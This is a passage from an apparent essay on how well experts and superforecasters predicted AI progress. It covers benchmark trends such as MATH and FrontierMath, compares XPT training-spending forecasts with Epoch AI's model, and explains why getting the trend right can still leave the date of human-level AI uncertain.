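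Picking which trend to extend can take judgement, as it did with scores on the MATH benchmark. Before Minerva, the best score had barely moved for a year, and extending that line to 2024 would have given about 7% again. A line from the old score to Minerva's would have reached 100% during 2023, which was much closer to what happened. Forecasters had to decide whether Minerva's score was a freak result or the start of a new trend, and understanding how Google had achieved it would have helped.

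This is a convincing defence of experts' forecasts for benchmarks a year or two ahead, but it would be stronger if they had chosen trends equally well elsewhere. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts for spending on the largest AI training runs with the assumptions in a model by Epoch AI. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates:

| Source | Growth per year | Time for spending to double |
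|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | 34% to 91% | 1.1 to 2.4 years |
| Superforecasters | 6% to 11% | 7 to 11 years |
| Experts of all kinds | 6% to 20% | 4 to 13 years |

Spending on training is one of the main causes of progress in AI, and the experts expected it to grow almost as slowly as the superforecasters did. Their forecasts of how quickly algorithms would become more efficient were only slightly closer to Epoch AI's figures than the superforecasters' were. Those figures are assumptions, not outcomes. The experts also include specialists in nuclear weapons and disease, so AI experts alone may have done better. Still, the comparison gives little sign that expertise in general helped people predict the right trend.

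Knowledgeable people can also extrapolate too far from a new trend. In the 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3's release was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. Epoch AI's analyst knew that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. In May 2025, he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% would be a reasonable forecast, but the score was 40.7%. He later blamed his reading of the difficulty levels and too much confidence in o3's jump.

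Even a correct forecast of the trend does not establish how high the scores must go before AI reaches human level, and this matters more for longer-range forecasts. Suppose experts correctly predict that a measure of AI ability will double every year. If human-level AI requires ten times the present level, it is a little over three years away. If it requires a thousand times the present level, it is ten years away, and if it requires a million times, twenty. Experts could therefore be right about the trend and still wrong about the date by more than a decade.
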